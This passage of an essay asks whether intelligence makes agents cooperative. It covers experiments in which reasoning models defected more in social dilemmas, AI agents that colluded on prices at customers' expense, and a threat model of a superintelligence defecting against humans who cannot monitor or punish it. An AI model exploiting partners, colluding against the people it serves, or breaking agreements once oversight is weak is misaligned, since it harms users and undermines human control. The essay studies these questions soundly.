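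Reasoning versions may differ from the others in their training as well as in how long they think, so Li and Shirado also varied the amount of reasoning in a single model. GPT-4o contributed to the public good 96 percent of the time when it answered directly, but 33 percent of the time when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also reduced cooperation by more than half.

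These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that better thinking makes an agent kinder. They fit better with the idea that it helps an agent plan for its own benefit, since defecting earns more in a single round. But nobody told the models to maximise their own points, and the points were worth nothing to them. A model trained on many game theory textbooks might have treated the game as an exam question and defected because that was the expected answer. In one example, GPT-4o's list of reasoning steps ended with maximising self-interest. Li and Shirado also point out that they counted the reasoning steps but didn't measure the quality of the reasoning.

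#### When the game continued

If the reasoning models were good at planning, they should have cooperated more once the game was repeated. Li and Shirado had groups of four models play ten rounds of the public goods game. The researchers didn't tell the models in advance that the game would continue, but after each round the models learned what the others had done and that they would play again with the same group.

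Groups made up entirely of o1 still cooperated only about 20 percent of the time and earned an average of 740 points, compared with 3,932 for groups of only GPT-4o. These figures seem to count only what a group gained beyond its starting points, in which case the maximum was 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 did better at first by taking advantage of GPT-4o's contributions. GPT-4o then became less cooperative, and both models ended up with less than members of a group of only GPT-4o.

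Higher-scoring Warwick students learned to cooperate, but o1 didn't. This suggests that o1 was poor at this kind of planning, even though it was much better than GPT-4o at difficult reasoning problems. However, the models had a harder task. The students played against one partner at a time and could punish a defector directly. In a group of four, a player who stops contributing to punish one defector also hurts the other two. The students also had many games to learn from, and knew how likely each game was to continue.

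The differences between developers are as striking as the effect of reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in 96 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas when it used reasoning, while DeepSeek-V3, which didn't, cooperated in only three. How the companies built or trained their models evidently matters a great deal. Li and Shirado don't claim that AI is fundamentally unable to cooperate, and they note that models often do so when someone specifies that they should care about others. All the models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

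Cooperation is also an imperfect measure of morality, because a group of machines could work together perfectly and still treat people badly. When models in the simulated vending competition emailed one another to coordinate prices, they cooperated at their customers' expense. In the original story behind the prisoner's dilemma, the two players are suspects who cooperate by keeping quiet to the police.

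### What if nobody can retaliate?

If the planning explanation is right, the future depends on whether a superintelligence would gain from cooperating with us. Cooperating for gain is the first of the three routes from intelligence to benevolence that Fox and Shulman considered in 2010. In a talk that year, Fox argued that this kind of benevolence depends on other people's ability to monitor, punish and reward, and that we may not be able to do any of these to a superintelligence. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010), by Lincoln Cannon (not the Cannon who wrote with Müller), summarises the talk.

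In the Warwick game, whether defection is the better strategy depends on whether the partner can detect it and retaliate. Against a partner who retaliates, a player who always defects can expect 125 points, compared with 192 for a player who cooperates. If the partner can't tell that the player is defecting and keeps cooperating, the defector gets 50 points every round, or 200 on average, which is more than cooperation earns. Better planners will notice this more reliably.

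Even a little monitoring makes cooperating the better choice in that game, because defecting earns only 2 extra points. A 3 percent chance in each round that the partner will notice and start defecting too is enough. But monitoring works only if a defector expects to lose more from retaliation than it gains by defecting. If defecting against a cooperator earned 120 points instead of 50, a defector would expect 120 + 75 = 195 points even if the partner always retaliated from the next round on, which is more than it would expect from cooperating. A machine that could gain permanent control of a country by breaking one agreement would be in a similar position.

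There is some evidence that people also cooperate less when they know they have the advantage. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because more intelligent players put less trust in less able partners. In another game, where both players want to coordinate but each prefers a different outcome, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred. But cooperation didn't seem to change in two Warwick sessions where students learned their own scores and the session's average. Knowing that a particular partner is less able may matter more than knowing the general level of the group.

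A superintelligence might still have to cooperate with other machines that were powerful enough to retaliate. That would give it a reason to keep its agreements with them, but not necessarily with us. The machines might even benefit from agreeing on how to divide up what people own.

Fox also considered what Cannon calls axiomatic benevolence, in which kindness is part of the machine's goals and doesn't depend on rewards. He argued that neither simple nor complex goals necessarily produce it. Fox and Shulman's other two routes both involve this kind of benevolence. In one, the machine comes to value human welfare for its own sake, which depends on whether reflection can change its final goals. In the other, it keeps a benevolent disposition, which developers must first have given it.

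If they succeed, the human evidence is somewhat encouraging. Higher scorers at Warwick were better at sticking to a plan when a small immediate gain tempted them to abandon it. A capable machine that truly aimed to help people might likewise be more dependable than a less capable one with the same aim. But the same ability would also help a machine with a harmful aim cause harm more reliably.

### Clever criminals

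If we can learn little about machines' goals from human test scores, neither pessimists nor optimists can rely much on those scores. A few brilliant fraudsters don't count against a correlation between intelligence and kindness, because one as modest as 0.25 leaves room for many such people.

High-IQ fraudsters aren't evidence for the orthogonality thesis either. They typically want money, comfort or admiration, as most people do. They show that a person with a high IQ can behave badly, but not that a mind could be superb at steering the world and want only paperclips. Support for that claim has to come from arguments about how such a mind could work, such as Armstrong's example of an Oracle connected to a paperclip maximiser.

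The studies of cooperation can't refute the thesis either, because they show a correlation and the thesis is a claim about what is possible. Height and lifts are closely correlated among buildings, but an architect could still design a skyscraper without a lift. Similarly, even if every clever person who ever lived had been kind, a clever machine could still not be kind.

A correlation can be evidence about a new case only if that case resembles the ones in the sample. The next skyscraper will probably have a lift because people will need to reach the top floor, as they do in other skyscrapers. To argue similarly that the next AI will probably be kind, we would need to know that whatever connects intelligence with kindness in people is also present in the machine. A pessimist who expects the machine to be ruthless because powerful people often are would need to know the same about whatever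 connects power with ruthlessness.

Someone who dismisses the studies of cooperation because they concern people's test scores can't then cite the higher incomes of people with high IQs as evidence that a superintelligence would get what it wanted. Tests of what machines can do, such as METR's long tasks, are better evidence for that claim.
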